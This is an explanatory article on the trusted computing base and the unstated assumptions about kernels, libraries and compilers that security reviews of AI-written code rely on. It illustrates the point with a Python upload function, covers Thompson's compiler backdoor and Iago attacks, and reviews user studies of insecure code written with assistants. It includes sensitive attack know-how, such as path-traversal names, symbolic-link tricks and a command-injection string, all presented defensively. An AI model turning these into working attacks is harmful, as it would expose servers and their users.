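# The trusted codebase: what security evaluations of AI-written code assume about operating systems and libraries

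## What a trusted computing base is

A trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security policy. Everything outside it can fail, or even be controlled by an attacker, without breaking that policy. The idea comes from American military computing of the 1970s, but it applies to any program, because every program runs on software that its author did not write. This software includes an operating system, libraries of ready-made functions, a compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and a runtime, the support code that runs alongside the program to allocate memory or read files. People who assess the security of a program, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, usually examine the program and assume that the software it runs on is correct.

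### One function and what it relies on

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a function that saves an uploaded picture in the folder `/srv/uploads`, under a name that the user chose. The policy is that no upload may create or change a file outside that folder. A competent answer in Python, for a Linux server, might be:

```python
def save_upload(name, data):
    path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join("/srv/uploads", name))
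    if not path.startswith("/srv/uploads/"):
        raise ValueError("bad name")
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
```

The danger here is path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads the program to the wrong file. Two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so `../../etc/passwd` leads out of the uploads folder to the system's list of user accounts. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared three AI models on identical prompts and found path traversal in code from all of them, including every script written to watch a folder for changes. Only three of the vulnerabilities in the comparison were unique to one model.

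The function above does better than that, and a reviewer could reasonably approve it, but its safety also depends on much outside those six lines.

`join` combines the folder and the name into one path, and `normpath` resolves any double dots in the result. Each function has a contract, which covers what it promises to do and what it requires of its caller. According to Python's *os.path* documentation, if the second part is an absolute path (one that starts from the top of the file system), `join` discards the first part, so joining `/home/foo` and `/home/bar` gives `/home/bar`. If a user names a picture `/etc/passwd`, `join` therefore returns a path outside the folder even though the name contains no double dots, and only the `startswith` line stops the write.

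Static analysis, which searches source code for flaws without running it, can catch a missing check of this kind. It often works by tracing data from where a user supplies it to where it could do harm. The analyser seldom reads the library's own code. It uses a library model, a description of what `join` and `normpath` do, and a wrong description gives a wrong answer. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, used static analysis to narrow down candidates in a search of GitHub, the code-sharing site, for one path-traversal pattern. Because static analysis raises false alarms, they then attacked the remaining projects. They ran each one in a container, planted a file with random contents outside the served folder, and sent requests for it. A response containing those contents confirmed the vulnerability. Such an attack tests the real library, runtime and kernel as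 well as the program, but only the versions on the test machine.

Operating systems also treat file names differently. `Index.html` and `index.html` are normally two files on Linux, but one file on Windows and on a Mac with default settings. If code enforced a second rule, that no user may replace `index.html`, by comparing names letter by letter, this difference would break that rule, though not the policy about the folder. Python's `normcase` function is meant to even out such differences, but it lower-cases names only on Windows and returns them unchanged everywhere else, including on Macs. Windows also reserves some names for devices. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), an article for Go programmers, describes a program that tries to create a file called `CONOUT$` inside a trusted folder and ends up printing to the console.

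Symbolic links, which are folder entries that point somewhere else, can also defeat the check. If `/srv/uploads/avatars` is a link to `/etc`, the name `avatars/passwd` passes because the check only examines text, and the program writes the file in `/etc`. Neil gives a plausible way for an attacker to plant the link: a program that unpacks an archive may extract a link and then extract a second file through it.

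A more careful author would resolve all links first and check the result. But an attacker can replace an ordinary folder with a link after the check and before the program calls `open`, which then follows the link. Neil's remedy is `os.Root`, a type added in Go 1.24. The program opens the folder once and then asks for files relative to that open folder, and any request that would escape it fails. On Unix systems, `os.Root` uses a family of kernel calls named `openat`.

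The same source code can be safe on one runtime and open to attack on another. Go programs can also run on Node.js, a JavaScript runtime whose file functions do not include the `openat` family, so the race between check and use remains there. On WASI, an interface for running WebAssembly programs outside a browser, the protection depends on the implementation. Runtimes also have ordinary bugs. Python's `open` calls into a large interpreter written in C, where a mishandled input can corrupt memory. Engineers look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find crashes.

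That interpreter arrived on the server as machine code. If the compiler that produced it mistranslated the string comparison behind `startswith`, the processor would not perform the check, even though it appears in the source code.

When the program asks to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the permissions on the folder against the account under which the program runs. This check is a second line of defence. A web server whose account has no right to write to `/etc` cannot overwrite anything there, however bad its path handling. But the account can write to many other places, such as the server's logs and often its code, and the kernel will allow those writes. The permission check only works if the processor stops ordinary programs from reading the kernel's memory or issuing privileged instructions.

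For some programs, formal verification can provide a machine-checked proof that the program meets a written specification, which here would be "every file this function writes lies under `/srv/uploads`". Such a proof needs an environment model, a mathematical description that stands in for the real processor and operating system. If the model leaves out symbolic links, the proof can succeed even though the attack with `avatars` still works.

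### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

The US Air Force met this problem around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel of experts the Air Force had paid to study it. The panel was worried about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can write and run programs. Locking the computer room doesn't stop such users, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of programs.

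Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Every time any program refers to another program, a piece of data or a device, something compares the reference with a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" in the cells. The hardware and software that carry out the comparison must satisfy three requirements:

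- nobody can tamper with them;
- they run on every reference, without exception;
- they are small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, GCOS III on a Honeywell 635. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off, so the check did not run on every reference. GCOS as a whole did not qualify as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. It was also not tamperproof, since testers had already broken in several times. Anderson thought the same criticism applied to every other system on the market.

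The upload function is no better. Its check is small, but it runs only when the program saves a file through that function. Any other code in the web server can call `open` directly.

Anderson's scheme explicitly assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protected the machine, and that the hardware worked. He said compilers should either be certified free of "trap-doors" or produce output that someone could check independently. He put little weight on failed break-in tests, writing that after one, the only thing one can say is that the security state of the system is unknown.

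The phrase "trusted computing base" (TCB) appears in two reports that Grace Nibaldi wrote at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation working for the Department of Defense. In October 1979, *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) described how to build a system by identifying every function that has to do with protection, separating those functions from the rest, and isolating them against tampering. The isolated functions form the trusted computing base, which includes hardware, firmware and microcode as well as software. Five weeks later, *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) gave a longer definition, in which a TCB is "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system" and implements Anderson's reference monitor.

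In the second report, Nibaldi also argued that because the TCB holds all the security-related mechanisms, a proof that it is valid implies that the rest of the system will behave correctly with respect to the policy. This makes the concept attractive, because nobody needs to examine the other programs on the machine, and the policy holds even if they are buggy or hostile.

This logic is hard to fault because of the word "all". The TCB includes, by definition, anything whose failure could break the policy, so the claim is always true, but a list of what the TCB contains can be wrong. If the list omits a component, the proof no longer covers the real system, although nothing in the proof will look wrong. The missing component has become an implicit assumption, something the analysis needs to be true but does not state. The symbolic link in the uploads folder is an example of such an assumption.

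Nibaldi proposed a proof method with three steps. The first step proves that a formal specification of the trusted computing base upholds a mathematical model of the policy, the second that the program matches the specification, and the third that the machine code correctly implements the program. The third step requires more proof, but it removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct. The method still assumes that the hardware is correct. Nibaldi noted that techniques for checking hardware had tended to emphasise exhaustive testing and would no doubt continue to.

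Nibaldi used the term two years before John Rushby, whom reference works often credit with it. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) puts the phrase in quotation marks and uses it for the combination of a security kernel (the small core that enforces the policy) and the "trusted processes" allowed to break the kernel's rules. Rushby's example is a program that queues documents for a printer. It must read documents at every level of classification, so it runs at the highest level. Under the military rules, however, a highly classified program may not alter anything less classified, because doing so could leak secrets downwards, and deleting a file counts as altering it. The queue program therefore cannot delete a document it has printed, and the practical solution was to exempt it from the rule.

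Rushby argued that once such exemptions exist, a proof about the kernel alone is not enough, and one has to verify the kernel and the exempt programs together. The formal models of the time did not cover how properties proved of one combine with properties proved of the other. He saw "no real justification for speaking of the 'verification' of the security" of these systems. This objection to Nibaldi's claim is more serious than the worry that the list of components is incomplete, since it applies even when the list is complete. Rushby proposed dividing the system into isolated parts with few channels between them, so that each part has a narrow requirement that one can state and prove separately.

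The Department of Defense turned the idea into a standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* dates the orange cover to 15 August 1983. The edition of Department of Defense (1985) made the criteria mandatory for the department's own evaluations of systems handling classified data. It defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms within a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. Its glossary adds that enforcement also depends on the people who run the system entering the right settings, such as each user's clearance.

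The Orange Book sorts systems into classes, from D, for those that don't qualify for any higher class, up to A1. In the lower classes, confidence comes mostly from testing. Class B3 requires a TCB small enough to analyse, and A1 adds formal specification and verification of the design. The ordering reflects the fact that the more code a TCB contains, the harder it is to be confident that it meets the reference monitor's requirements in all circumstances. The Orange Book puts systems that had security added after they were built in the lower classes, because their TCB spreads over most of the system and its trustworthiness can be judged only by testing, which can't be exhaustive for something so complex.

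The upload function runs on such a system. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were too many. In the Stanford lecture notes *Trust and Operating Systems*, Rosenblum puts the Linux kernel alone at more than eight million lines of code.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) considered the Orange Book only an interim stage, because it concentrated on preventing disclosure and gave too little attention to networks and the integrity of data. An upload that overwrites the wrong file, for example, is a failure of integrity. Later evaluation schemes, including the international Common Criteria, changed the classes but kept the concept of the TCB.

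### Trusted, trustworthy, and for which policy

In this literature, "trusted" means relied upon, and "trustworthy" means deserving of that reliance. The upload function relies on `normpath` by calling it, whether or not `normpath` is correct. Rosenblum treats over-trust as a property of the person who trusts and untrustworthiness as a property of the thing trusted. He adds that an application is only as trustworthy as the operating system it runs on. A thorough review of AI-written code can therefore raise confidence in that code, but not in anything beneath it.

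According to Rosenblum, people rely on underlying software such as Linux because they have never thought about it, have no other option, or have had no trouble so far. He considers the last reason a trap because people stop examining a system that appears to work.

What belongs to the TCB depends on the policy, so AI-written code can be inside or outside it. For example, a web server might host a photo site on a machine that several companies share. Under one policy, no company's account may read another company's files. The kernel enforces this. An attacker who took over the web server completely, including the upload function, would still have only one account's rights, so the web server is outside the TCB for this policy. Under a second policy, no customer of the photo site may read or replace another customer's pictures. All the pictures belong to the same account, so the kernel can't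 distinguish between customers. Only the web server's own code can, so for this policy the TCB includes the web server, its libraries and the six lines above.

The Orange Book says that application software may have to enforce a policy about things that have meaning only within the application, and that the TCB then includes the parts of the application essential to enforcing it. Nibaldi expected the precise policy to vary with the organisation. So no one can say definitely whether a piece of code is secure until someone specifies the policy, and most requests to an AI system for code do not include one.

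### Four ways an assumption fails

An assumption about underlying software can fail because the programmer misunderstood what a library does. The library then works as documented, and the fault is in the program. Akhoundali and colleagues searched for a mistake of this type. Programmers built small file servers in Node.js by passing the requested path to `path.join`, apparently believing that the result would stay inside the served folder, but `path.join` resolves double dots and can return a path outside it. The search confirmed 1,756 vulnerable projects. The mistake lasted some fifteen years, and the researchers think this was because programmers tested their servers with a web browser or the command-line tool curl. Both remove the double dots before sending the request, so the attack seemed not to work. Chatbots of the time had learned the pattern too. They produced vulnerable code in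 76 of 80 attempts when asked for such a server, and in 56 of 80 when asked for a secure one.

Programmers sometimes misread a function because its name is misleading. Python's `commonprefix` compares paths character by character, so for `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib` it returns `/usr/l`, although its name suggests that it finds a shared folder. Python is deprecating it in version 3.15 because programmers can easily introduce path traversal with it. The upload function would have had a similar flaw without the final slash in `"/srv/uploads/"`, because the name `../uploads-old/a.png` leads to a neighbouring folder whose path also begins with `/srv/uploads`.

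Another cause is that behaviour differs between platforms or versions. A programmer may read the contract correctly for one machine, but the code then runs on another. Before Python 3.13, `isabs`, which reports whether a path is absolute, returned `True` on Windows for a path that starts with a single backslash. It now returns `False`. If a Windows version of the upload function used only `isabs` to check names, it would reject `\Windows\a.png` before the upgrade to 3.13 but accept it afterwards, and `join` would then resolve the name from the root of the drive. The program's own code would not have changed, so reviewing its history would not reveal the problem.

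The component may also have a defect, meaning that it breaks its own contract. Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) reports that Windows device names such as `CON` and `PRN` could get around the path-traversal protection in `path.normalize`, the function that cleans paths. An earlier fix for a related flaw had been incomplete. The defect affected only Windows, so a test on Linux would have missed it, which shows that the categories can overlap. Python had a more serious case that June. Its library for unpacking archives offers a filter for untrusted archives, but OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025), an entry in a public database of known flaws, reports that an archive could write files anywhere on the system even with the filter on. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. A programmer who followed the documentation was still exposed, and could only install the corrected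 version.

Finally, someone may have tampered with the component. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can plant a back door in the programs it compiles, with no trace in their source code. The best-known recent case, from 2024, involved xz, a compression library. According to Rosenblum, a person using the name Jia Tan spent several years posing as a helpful volunteer, while other accounts pressed the library's tired maintainer to accept the help. Once Tan had permission to change the code, he added a hidden back door. It reached sshd, the program through which administrators log in to Linux machines remotely, because sshd used the system's logging library, which in turn used xz. Tan also persuaded a public fuzzing service to disable a check that would have exposed the back door. Somebody looking into a small slowdown in sshd discovered it before most systems had installed it.

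## What a security result proves when it rests on assumptions

When a library has a hidden defect, a reviewer can read the upload function without making a single mistake and still reach a false conclusion about the server. This is possible because a security result has a conditional form:

If assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ hold, the program has property P.

For the upload function, P is that every file it writes lies under `/srv/uploads`. A₁ might be that `normpath` works as documented, A₂ that the folder contains no symbolic links, and A₃ that the compiler translated the Python interpreter correctly. A good review establishes the conditional that P is true if all the assumptions are. Whether P holds on a particular server also depends on facts about that server. If the folder contains a link, the conditional is still true, but it no longer shows that uploads stay in the folder. They may still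 stay there if the link points to another place inside it.

Two competent reviewers can therefore disagree without either being wrong. One lists "no symbolic links" as an assumption and approves the function, while the other expects the function to handle links and rejects it. Successful attacks are simpler to interpret, because if a tester gets a file written outside the folder, P is false on that machine regardless of what anyone assumed.

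### Checking one component at a time

Few people could analyse a program, its libraries and its kernel at once, but assume-guarantee reasoning lets them analyse one component at a time. Each component has a contract that states what it requires from other components and what it guarantees. The analyst checks that each component meets its guarantees, assuming the others meet theirs. If every component passes, and the guarantees of other components cover all its requirements, the whole system should work.

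Such assumptions can be circular. Suppose a program behaves well as long as its library does, and the library behaves well as long as the program does. Both statements are also true of a program and a library that misbehave from the start. Analysts usually avoid this problem by arguing forward in time. They show that everything starts in a good state and that no component can be the first to break its contract, so no component ever breaks it.

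*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) uses an assumption of this kind to verify the driver for a network card. The driver passes packets to another component of the operating system through queues in shared memory, and there are rules for using the queues. The researchers proved that the driver follows the rules as long as the other component does. Their model lets that component do anything the rules allow, so the proof covers any component that follows the rules, but not one that breaks them.

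They also assume that the card meets its specification and that the kernel and its support libraries don't malfunction. The system runs on seL4, a small kernel that other researchers have proved will not crash, so part of this assumption is the conclusion of another proof. But the driver needs more from the kernel than not crashing, and nobody had yet verified that the kernel calls behind the support library do what they should.

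The driver's source code and the compiler also have separate proofs, which no single theorem yet joins. Rushby's 1981 complaint that proofs about the parts did not add up to a proof about the system still applies here, although the researchers acknowledge this gap and plan to close it.

### How small doubts add up

Let p₀ be the chance that the analysis of the program is wrong, for instance because the reviewer overlooked a bug. Let p₁ to pₙ be the chances that each of the assumptions is false. If the analysis is right and every assumption holds, the program has the property. So the result can fail only if at least one of these things has gone wrong, and the chance of that is never greater than the sum of the separate chances:

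P(result fails) ≤ p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ

Suppose the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong and there are ten assumptions, each with a 0.5% chance of being false. The result then has at most a 6% chance of failing. A perfect analysis of the program would lower that limit only to 5%, while halving each assumption's chance of being false would lower it to 3.5%. These numbers are invented, but in general, once the program has had a careful review, most of the remaining doubt may concern software that the reviewer never looked at.

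The bound holds however the failures are related. The chance that at least one occurs is about 5.8% if they are independent, can be as low as 1% if they all tend to occur together, and reaches 6% only if no two ever occur together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same bound to an argument about AI and cyberattacks, mistakenly gives independence as the condition for equality, but this doesn't affect the bound.

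Part of the paper's argument concerns how quickly a company could detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline. It depends on seven separate judgements, each of which must be about 99.3% certain to give 95% confidence in the conclusion. With lower figures, chosen for illustration, multiplying the probabilities gave a confidence of 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the bound based on their sum gave no assurance.

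The method behind that calculation comes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes adding up doubts as sound but often highly conservative. More thorough arguments also score worse, because every extra claim lowers the calculated confidence. An audit that lists ten assumptions looks weaker than one that lists two, even if both depend on all ten.

Counting the unlisted assumptions in p₀ solves this. A conditional claim is false if it omits a necessary condition, so leaving out symbolic links is an error in the analysis. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) allows for this kind of doubt by letting the inference from premises to conclusion add its own uncertainty.

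Finding a source for the numbers is much harder, because nobody knows the chance that a given kernel will break its contract in a way that matters to a given program. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 people who work with safety arguments, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such figures to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help, not as absolute probabilities. The bound, too, is useful only for those purposes.

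It also treats every false assumption as fatal, which is too pessimistic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that avoids this. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument against it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of the catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

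In the extreme case, a proof that a program can't be broken sets P(X | A) to zero, so all the remaining risk is in the second term, where A is false. Ord and his co-authors had accidents in mind, such as a physics experiment with unforeseen effects, where a flaw in the argument may well do no harm. In security, an attacker may be looking for a false assumption to exploit, which raises P(X | not A).

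Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the risk, since both would have to be flawed. But two arguments can easily share an assumption, which makes them less independent. For example, if a human reviewer and a static analyser both rely on the same wrong description of `normpath`, they will both approve the same unsafe function.

### One kernel under many programs

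Programs that share software can all fail together, a risk that the figure for a single program doesn't show. Suppose a thousand programs each depend on a kernel with a 0.5% chance of a fatal flaw. If each program had its own, independently written kernel, about five would fail on average, and the chance that none failed would be under 1%. If they all use the same kernel, there is a 99.5% chance that none fails because of it and a 0.5% chance that all of them do. The average is five in both cases, but an organisation that can cope with five broken programs may not survive if all thousand break.

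For the same reason, checking a thousand programs on one kernel doesn't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the kernel.

Relying on shared software also has an advantage. In *SoK*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) surveyed the security of zkVMs, which run a program and produce a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. They note that one zkVM can be a point of failure for many unrelated applications, and that verifying it can therefore secure a whole ecosystem. The same is true of kernels and popular libraries, where removing a doubt about the shared code removes it for every program that depends on that code.

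### Writing the assumptions down

Under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that followed the Orange Book, a vendor who wants a product certified must write a document called a security target. It describes the product, the threats it should resist, and the assumptions about its operational environment, such as who has physical access and how well trained the administrators are. The evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. The standard American requirements for application software include the assumption that the application runs on a trustworthy platform, including the runtime. The certificate for such an application is therefore explicitly conditional, and a customer who installs the application on a badly maintained server can't rely on the certificate.

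A list of assumptions depends on somebody thinking of the right items. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) uses the term "trust assumption" for a choice, explicit or implicit, to trust some part of the world to behave as expected. One of its examples is the compiler, which most analysts would leave out of a security analysis.

In the method of Haley and his co-authors, the analyst writes a two-part argument. The formal part shows that the system meets its security requirements if the trust assumptions hold, and the informal part gives reasons for believing each assumption. If the analyst can't complete the argument, either the system can't meet a requirement in its present setting or the designers have to supply more information. The researchers tried this method on an air traffic control project.

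An example from Haley and colleagues shows how much of a program's setting can affect its security. An executive has confidential figures in a spreadsheet, which the company could protect with a lock on her office door or with encryption in the program. Neither works if she uses software that reads the screen aloud and her office isn't soundproof. No list could cover every such detail. Haley and colleagues accept that every argument contains at least the trust assumption that whatever the analyst left out will do no harm.

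For programs with machine-checked proofs, Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, divides the trusted computing base into three parts:

- formal models, such as a mathematical description of a processor, which have to match the real thing;
- components without a detailed model, about which the proof only makes assumptions, often including the compiler, the runtime and the operating system;
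- the tools that check the proof.

The division is useful because each part calls for different work. People can test a model against the system it describes. Kolozyan and colleagues describe a team that compared the tables in its zkVM model with the real code, trying every input for tables of up to 65,536 entries and random inputs for larger ones.

Kumar's strategy for the components without a model was to replace assumptions with proofs. He and his colleagues built a compiler for the CakeML language and proved it correct down to its own machine code. The compiler's correctness no longer had to be assumed, but an unverified program still has to wrap the compiler's output in the right format before an ordinary operating system can load it.

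A proof checker can be small enough for a person to read. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) mentions a checker of fewer than 2,700 lines for proofs about machine code. But a checker is itself a compiled program, so its results also depend on the compiler, and Kumar concedes that this regress has to stop somewhere.

Researchers differ on whether the specification belongs in the TCB. Kumar leaves it out and treats whether a theorem means what people think it means as a separate caveat. Kolozyan and colleagues include the statement of the theorem because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a useless statement. For example, "Every file this function writes lies under `/srv/uploads`" is true of a function that never writes a file. On either view, a person has to read the theorem and judge whether it states the intended property.

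### A flaw that is not in the source code

A reviewer who reads source code assumes that the machine code matches it. Anderson's panel worried about this in 1972 and wanted compilers certified free of trap-doors. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) made the worry famous by showing that the assumption can fail even if the compiler's source code is available and clean.

Thompson's argument starts with how compilers are built. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use an earlier version to compile each new one. A compiled compiler can therefore contain information that its source code lacks. His harmless example is `\n`, which C programmers write for a new line. The compiler's source can define `\n` as `\n`, without giving the number that represents a new line on that machine. The number exists only in the compiled compiler, which passes it on to the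 next version.

A back door can survive in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that inserts one when it compiles the login program, and that copies the whole modification into any new compiler it compiles. After installing it, the attacker can restore the compiler's original source code. Anyone who then reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, because the malicious code is only in the compiled programs.

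Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of a compiler. Taken literally, the moral rules out using computers, since no one creates all of that alone.

Wheeler argues in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* that the real problem was the lack of a practical way to check, not trust itself, because everybody has to trust others for most things. His method uses a second compiler to check, for example, whether a company's compiler executable is really the result of that executable compiling the compiler's source code.

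1. The company compiles the source with an unrelated compiler, T, which gives a new executable, B. A and B will normally look quite different, since different compilers produce different machine code. But if A and T are honest, A and B are translations of the same source and should behave alike.
2. The company uses B to compile the same source again, which gives C. Since B should behave like A, it should produce what A would have produced, which is A itself.
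3. The company compares C with A, bit by bit. If they are identical, A matches its source code.

If A contains a back door of Thompson's kind, C will differ from A unless T contains a matching one. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one that he had corrupted on purpose. He also gave a formal proof, which rests on assumptions such as that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. An attacker can defeat the method only by making one of the assumptions false. The obvious way is to tamper with both compilers, which is difficult when the defender can choose T after the attack, or even write it.

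A match under Wheeler's method shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source. It also doesn't rule out unexpected behavior added by the compiler's makers. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to the programs it compiled in order to collect usage data. Wheeler says his method would not typically detect this. Hardware is even harder to check, because there is no simple way to compare two chips bit by bit.

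Reproducible builds apply comparison to ordinary software. Developers set up the build process so that the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Several people can then build the program independently and compare results, which will expose tampering on one person's machine. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, however, they will all get the same corrupted file. Diverse double-compiling addresses that problem. Neither technique would have stopped the xz back door, because it was already in the files that people were compiling.

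### A kernel that gives false answers

A program can also be compromised even when its machine code is exactly what the reviewer approved. On an ordinary computer, a hostile kernel can read or change a program's memory. In the 2000s, researchers tried to remove the kernel from the TCB by preventing this. The Overshadow system, for example, encrypts a program's memory whenever the kernel is running and detects any changes, but the kernel still answers the program's system calls.

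Checkoway and Shacham (2013) showed in *Iago Attacks* that a malicious operating system can subvert a program just through the values it returns from system calls, even if it can't access the program's memory. They named the attacks after the character in *Othello* who ruins the hero by what he tells him.

One example is the Apache web server, which runs as several processes. Each process asks the kernel for its process ID and uses it to make its random numbers different from those of the other processes. A hostile kernel can give two processes the same ID at different times. They may then produce the same random values, which lets the kernel replay an old encrypted connection and perhaps repeat a payment. The kernel may not even have broken its contract, because Apache relied on IDs never being reused after a process ends, and nothing guarantees that.

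Another example is a program that only requests 100 bytes of memory. The standard C library handles the request and assumes that the memory information the kernel returns is correct. A kernel could make the program carry out any computation by returning false information. A proof that the program is safe could still be correct if its environment model included only kernels that return correct information.

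Checkoway and Shacham give several reasons why this is hard to prevent. The designers of the system calls never meant them for dealing with an untrusted party. Libraries also make system calls, so a programmer may not know which answers a program depends on. Programs also use answers for purposes other than the obvious one, as Apache did. For the experiments, they modified Linux to act as the hostile kernel. They did not run the attacks against any particular protection system, and they stress that they do not claim to have broken Overshadow.

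One possible defence is for a small trusted supervisor to check what the kernel returns, which ought to be easier than doing the kernel's work. Checkoway and Shacham doubt that checking is much easier for memory, because the supervisor might need a complete understanding of how the kernel manages it. Other researchers have put a library that does much of the operating system's work inside the protected area with the program. The program then makes fewer and simpler requests to the outside kernel, but the library becomes part of the TCB.

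Proof can help with the checks themselves. *BesFS* (Shinde, 2018) presents a file-system interface for programs in enclaves, which are areas of memory that the processor protects from the operating system. A machine-checked proof with 118 lemmas and two main theorems shows that the interface is safe against Iago attacks. The processor remains in the TCB. The interface covers only files, so a program that also requests memory or a process number from the kernel needs other protection for those results.

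## What programmers assume about libraries and operating systems

The BesFS proof specifies exactly what file behavior a program may rely on. Most programs have no such proof, and their assumptions are whatever the programmer believed. Researchers have studied these beliefs by giving programmers code to read or write, and by examining existing programs that misused software that was working as designed.

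### Puzzles with a misleading call

A library's API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions it offers to programmers. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) define a "blindspot" as a misunderstanding or oversight that leads a programmer to use such a function unsafely. They gave 109 developers, 70 of them professionals and the rest students, six short Java puzzles each. Four puzzles contained a function that programmers often misuse, and two contained a harmless one. The researchers told the developers that the study was about how they interpret code, and did not mention security to them.

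In one puzzle, a web application's `setDate` method puts `DATE` in front of the text it receives and passes the result to Java's `Runtime.exec` to run as a Windows command. If the text is `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, Windows sets the date and then shuts the server down. Participants had to pick the true statement from five, which was that the method might do more than change the date. Another puzzle used `deleteOnExit`, which deletes a temporary file when the Java runtime shuts down normally but not when it crashes, so confidential data can stay on the disk.

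Participants solved 46% of the puzzles without a blindspot and 29% of those with one. Random guessing among five statements would give 20%. Participants were about equally confident on both kinds, and neither years of programming nor skill in Java predicted who would notice the problem.

Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, repeated the experiment with 129 Python developers and 22 new puzzles. The gap was wider, at 74% against 36%, and professional experience again made no difference. But blindspots did the most harm in the simplest Python puzzles, rather than in the more complex ones as in Java, and a link with the personality trait of openness appeared only in Java.

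These figures probably overstate the effect of the library call itself. In the Java study, programmers answered a question about security after a blindspot puzzle but a question about what the code does after a harmless one, so the puzzles differed in more than the function. Both experiments also tested how programmers read code, and a programmer writing the same code might have looked the function up.

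One of the Python puzzles shows how hard these assumptions are to see. It relies on `input`, which runs the user's text as code in Python 2 but only returns the text in Python 3. A control puzzle, which should contain no blindspot, also calls `input`, and it is harmless only if the reader assumes Python 3.

The C function `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits in the destination. In an earlier interview, a developer who had missed a flaw involving `strcpy` explained the oversight by saying that because the function is in the standard library, "developers will assume it's OK to use."

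### Whether simpler libraries help

If programmers trust whatever a library offers, library designers could offer only safe choices. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* with 256 Python developers recruited from GitHub. Each developer attempted short encryption tasks with one of five cryptographic libraries, some of which were designed to be simple.

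The simplified libraries prevented some mistakes, such as choosing a weak cipher, by not offering the option. But people who used them still struggled when the documentation was poor, there were no code examples, or the library lacked something the task needed, such as a safe way to store a key. Good documentation with examples helped participants write working code even with a complicated library, but it did not make that code more secure. In about a fifth of the working solutions, the participant believed that insecure code was secure.

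Because each library came with its own documentation, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the interface from those of the documentation. It does show that simplifying the interface is not enough. Similarly, in the 2026 trials below, safe defaults protected programmers only in the cases the defaults covered.

### When an AI assistant chooses the call

A programmer who uses an AI assistant may never have chosen the library function. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) ran the first trial to study this across several languages, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related tasks. A randomly chosen 33 could use Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, and everyone could search the web.

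One task was almost the same as the upload function. Participants had to write Python code that opens a file but refuses any path outside `/safedir`. Four of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with four of the 14 without it. The assistant's code often checked that the path began with `/safedir` but did not resolve double dots or links first. People with the assistant were also significantly more likely to mishandle symbolic links. Those who got the task right either already knew to resolve the path or learned it from the web. The researchers suspect that having the assistant made people less likely to search.

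Some participants took library behaviour on trust. One said, "Yes I trust [the AI], it used library functions." In a digital signature task, the AI assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant worked out from an error message which library to import, tested that the code ran, and submitted it.

The trial does not prove that assistants make code less secure, though it is often cited as if it did. The control group had only 14 people, and the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) after Perry and colleagues allowed for experience and earlier security classes. In an earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with an assistant produced at most 10% more security bugs.

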